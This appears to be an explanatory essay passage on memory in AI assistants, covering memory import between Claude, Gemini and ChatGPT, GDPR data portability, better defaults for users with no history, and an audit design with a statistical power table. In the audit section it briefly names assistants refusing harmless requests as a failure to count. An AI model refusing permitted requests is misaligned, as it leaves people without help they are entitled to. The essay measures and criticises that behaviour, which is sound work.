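Claude and Gemini let users import memories from another assistant. The user pastes a ready-made prompt into the old assistant, which lists what it has stored. The user then pastes that list into the new one. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the feature is experimental, and Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Gemini also accepts whole chat histories in files of up to 5 GB. The import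 can take a day, and Google uses the imported chats to improve its services, including by training models.

Importing takes a few minutes and might save weeks of repetition, but neither company says in its instructions how much it improves answers. Importing can also carry over the old assistant's mistakes.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to access their data (Article 15) and the right to data portability (Article 20), as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* sets out. Portability covers data that people have provided themselves and includes direct transfer to another company where technically feasible. Direct transfers were mostly still a work in progress in March 2026, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026).

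The GDPR requires a company to hand over the data but doesn't require a competitor to accept it. The nurse in Bologna can therefore request her ChatGPT history but can't use Gemini's import feature, because Google doesn't offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Tech Policy Press' *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?* argues that European regulators should give portability high priority when they decide how to treat AI services.

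It is also unclear how much of a history should be portable. The Data Transfer Initiative's *Digging in on personal AI portability* (2024) argues that portability should cover what users create but not "inferred data". If the old assistant had inferred that a user prefers short letters, that preference might then not transfer, and the new assistant would have to infer it again from the chats.

Imports mainly help people who already have a history elsewhere. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* addresses people who have "spent months teaching another AI". In the earlier example about letter length, a user who wanted 500 words and imported 36 observations would cut her expected squared error from 4.00 to 0.13. A user with nothing to import would stay at 4.00, so the gap between them would grow.

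People who have kept memory off have little to transfer either. According to Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, ChatGPT users must switch memory on before exporting it and may have to wait a few hours for it to fill. Anthropic doesn't support moving data between personal Claude accounts, so someone whose history is split between two can't easily merge them.

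### Good answers without a history

Memory is on by default for individual Claude users. They can pause it, which keeps the stored memories for later, or reset it, which deletes them permanently. Either way, they have to repeat any relevant background. New users haven't chosen to go without memories, but they also have to provide this background themselves.

A good default starts with a sensible guess based on the kind of request. CAPE's results suggest that this can provide much of the benefit of personalization, at least for common preferences. The assistant should also use everything the person says in the current chat and state its important assumptions. If 80% of people want a polite letter, writing one and offering a firmer version requires a reply from only the other 20%, whereas asking about tone first requires a reply from everyone.

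The default also has to work in the user's language, because stating assumptions in English would not help someone who reads only Amharic. It shouldn't withhold answers just because the account is new.

Developers should publish separate quality results for responses without memory, because newcomers and people who opt out get only those responses, and an overall average can hide a decline in them. Suppose 80% of requests use memory and score 80, while the rest score 70, for an average of 78. If an update raises the score with memory to 84 and lowers the score without it to 66, the average rises to 80.4 even though users without stored history now get worse answers.

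### How to audit the gap

OpenAI tests how well ChatGPT's memory works. Anthropic says it evaluates memory to help keep users safe, but its description of the feature includes no results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish results broken down by length of history, rarity of preference and language.

An audit would need real user histories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used data from 80 recruited ChatGPT users, who requested it under the GDPR and donated it. A larger audit could collect histories the same way, but it would also have to recruit newcomers as they sign up, because they have no history to donate yet.

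Each participant would submit a set of requests, and the assistant would answer every request three times:

- without memory
- with the participant's own history
- with a stranger's history of the same length.

The stranger's history shows how much of any change comes from just adding text to the prompt. The main result for each person is

gain = result with own history − result without memory.

Auditors would then compare the average gain of people with short and long histories, common and rare preferences, and different languages. They could measure rarity with the support rate, using a set of comparisons that everyone completes. They should also cut some long histories to one, four and 16 chats. If those users still gain more than people who have only that many chats to begin with, the length of the history can't be the only cause of the difference.

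In an audit, results without memory matter as much as the gains from adding it. If newcomers already score lower without memory, personalization isn't the whole cause of the gap. They may be asking harder questions or have less practice writing requests. To compare languages, auditors would need equivalent requests in each one and human judges who know each language well.

The audit should report fit, accuracy and refusals separately, because better fit can hide lower accuracy. Participants would judge fit by comparing answers without knowing which ones used their history. Experts would check accuracy, and auditors would count how often the assistant refused harmless requests. PrefDisco already separates fit from accuracy, but its users are simulated.

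The next table estimates how many people and requests the audit would need. It assumes that personalization changes the result, for better or worse, on 30% of requests, and that users' true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each figure is the smallest difference in gain between two groups that the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level.

| Users in each group | 5 requests each | 20 requests each | 100 requests each |
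|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16.6 points | 9.9 points | 7.1 points |
| 200 | 7.4 points | 4.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 3.3 points | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |

A study of 80 people split into two groups could detect only a large gap between them. Combining three lengths of history, two levels of rarity and two languages gives 12 groups, so 200 people per group would mean 2,400 participants. If each participant made 20 requests and every request had three versions of the answer, the study would produce 144,000 answers. Even then, the estimated gain for any one person would have a standard error of about 12 points, too large to identify individuals whom memory harms. With 100 requests per person, the standard error would fall to about five points.

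A developer could run a simpler version on a much larger scale by turning memory off for a random sample of requests from people who had agreed to take part. It could then publish the gains from memory for each group without releasing anyone's chats. Outside auditors would still need enough access to check how the developer chose the sample and defined the groups.

### What each remedy does for the four groups

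| Remedy | Newcomers | Infrequent users | Atypical users | Users of non-dominant languages | Mainly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Helps from the first chat | Helps, but answers may be out of date by the next visit | May never ask about a rare taste | Reveals preferences but doesn't improve the model's language | Atypical users |
| Importing | Helps only with a history elsewhere | Usually little to import | Transfers evidence the model may still use badly | Transfers facts, with possible retrieval problems | Newcomers to AI and infrequent users |
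| Better default | Helps immediately | Helps on every visit | Favours common tastes | Helps only if developers improve it in that language | Atypical users |
| Audit | Detects a gap if it recruits at sign-up | Detects a gap if it seeks them out | Needs many participants to find enough of them | Needs skilled judges in each language | Languages and rare tastes with too few participants |

A few questions in simple Italian and a better default letter could help the nurse in Bologna, even on her second visit. The translator and the shopkeeper in Addis Ababa already have long histories, so more information about them would help less. To help the translator, developers would need to change how models learn rare preferences, as PAFO and Meta Reward Modeling try to do. To help the shopkeeper, they would need to improve the model's Amharic and its ability to find an Amharic note when he asks in English.
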